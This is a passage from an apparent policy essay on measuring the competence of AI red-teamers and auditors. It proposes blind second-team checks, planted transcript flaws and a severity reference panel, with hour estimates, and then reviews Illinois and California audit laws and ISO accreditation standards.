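The second team must not see the first team's results. Scurich and Albright cite a European study of firearms casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. Nobody knew the true answers in those cases, so the study can't show who was right, but it suggests that examiners who know a colleague's conclusion tend to go along with it. Repeating a quarter of a campaign would take about 75 hours, and the developer would have to give the second team access.

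**Severity ratings compared with a reference panel.** Once a year, each tester rates 12 written cases alone, and the team compares the ratings with those of five outside experts. This takes 64 hours in total, at two hours to write each case and 20 minutes for each person to rate it.

The panel's view is only a consensus. Scurich and Albright point out that in consensus scoring the majority can be wrong, and an unusually skilled person may lose marks for noticing what others missed. The panel should therefore give its ratings and reasons before the testers start, and the team should discuss large differences before treating them as mistakes. Scurich and Albright also recommend asking examiners how confident they are in each judgement. For AI testers, this would help to show whether someone can't tell serious cases from minor ones, or can but is reluctant to call anything serious.

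The table assumes that the second team repeats a quarter of two campaigns a year. All the hours are guesses.

| Check | What it tests | Hours a year | Results in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | Reading transcripts | 240 | 48 for the team, about 19 per tester |
| Second team | Attacks and elicitation | 150 | Perhaps 20 flaws to compare |
| Reference panel | Judging severity | 64 | 12 ratings per tester |

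The total of 454 hours is about 5% of the hypothetical team's working time. Outsiders would do some of the work, though they might want the team's help in return, and part of the time also counts as practice.

### What the law asks of AI auditors

None of the laws below requires an auditor to pass such a test. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally bill SB 315) comes closest to requiring proof of competence. Section 10(d) requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose systems). The section doesn't specify a test, an accreditation or any other way to demonstrate competence. An audit firm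 might meet the experience requirement through specialists it once hired, even if they have since left or lost practice.

The audit is also mainly a check on whether the developer has followed the Act's rules, including its own published safety framework. An auditor could confirm that a company ran the tests it promised without being able to run them well. The audit report must list the people involved and describe the method, so outsiders can ask about both. But the developer may stop auditors from taking notes or keeping copies, which would make it harder to use the audit as a training case or have a second team repeat it.

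CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* argues that the Illinois statute leaves open who will perform the audits. The frontier AI laws of California and New York don't require an audit. They require large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

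California has passed a law to register AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. Applicants must list any relevant certifications, but they don't need to have one. They must also explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy or reliability of their methods, and blind test results would be good evidence.

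Section 11549.83 requires the people assigned to an audit to "collectively possess" the knowledge and skills it needs. That is sensible for work that no single person can do, but the law doesn't require anyone to measure those skills. The public registry must include a statement that registration is not an endorsement by the state. The law doesn't seem to cover red-teaming that a developer commissions voluntarily, unless it is part of a compliance audit.

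There also appears to be no accreditation standard specifically for people who red-team frontier models. ISO/IEC 17025, under which Houston's forensic laboratory is accredited, covers testing laboratories in general. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets competence requirements for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems, meaning their policies and processes for handling AI. An auditor could be good at reviewing those without knowing how to jailbreak a model.

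California could still introduce a test, because AB 1405 allows the state's Government Operations Agency to adopt further professional standards on competence, which could include blind testing. Licensed accountants would be exempt from those standards as long as they followed their own profession's rules. An earlier version of another bill, SB 813, which a California State Assembly committee analysed, proposed a commission to write standards for AI auditors' assessments and criteria for designating qualified auditors.
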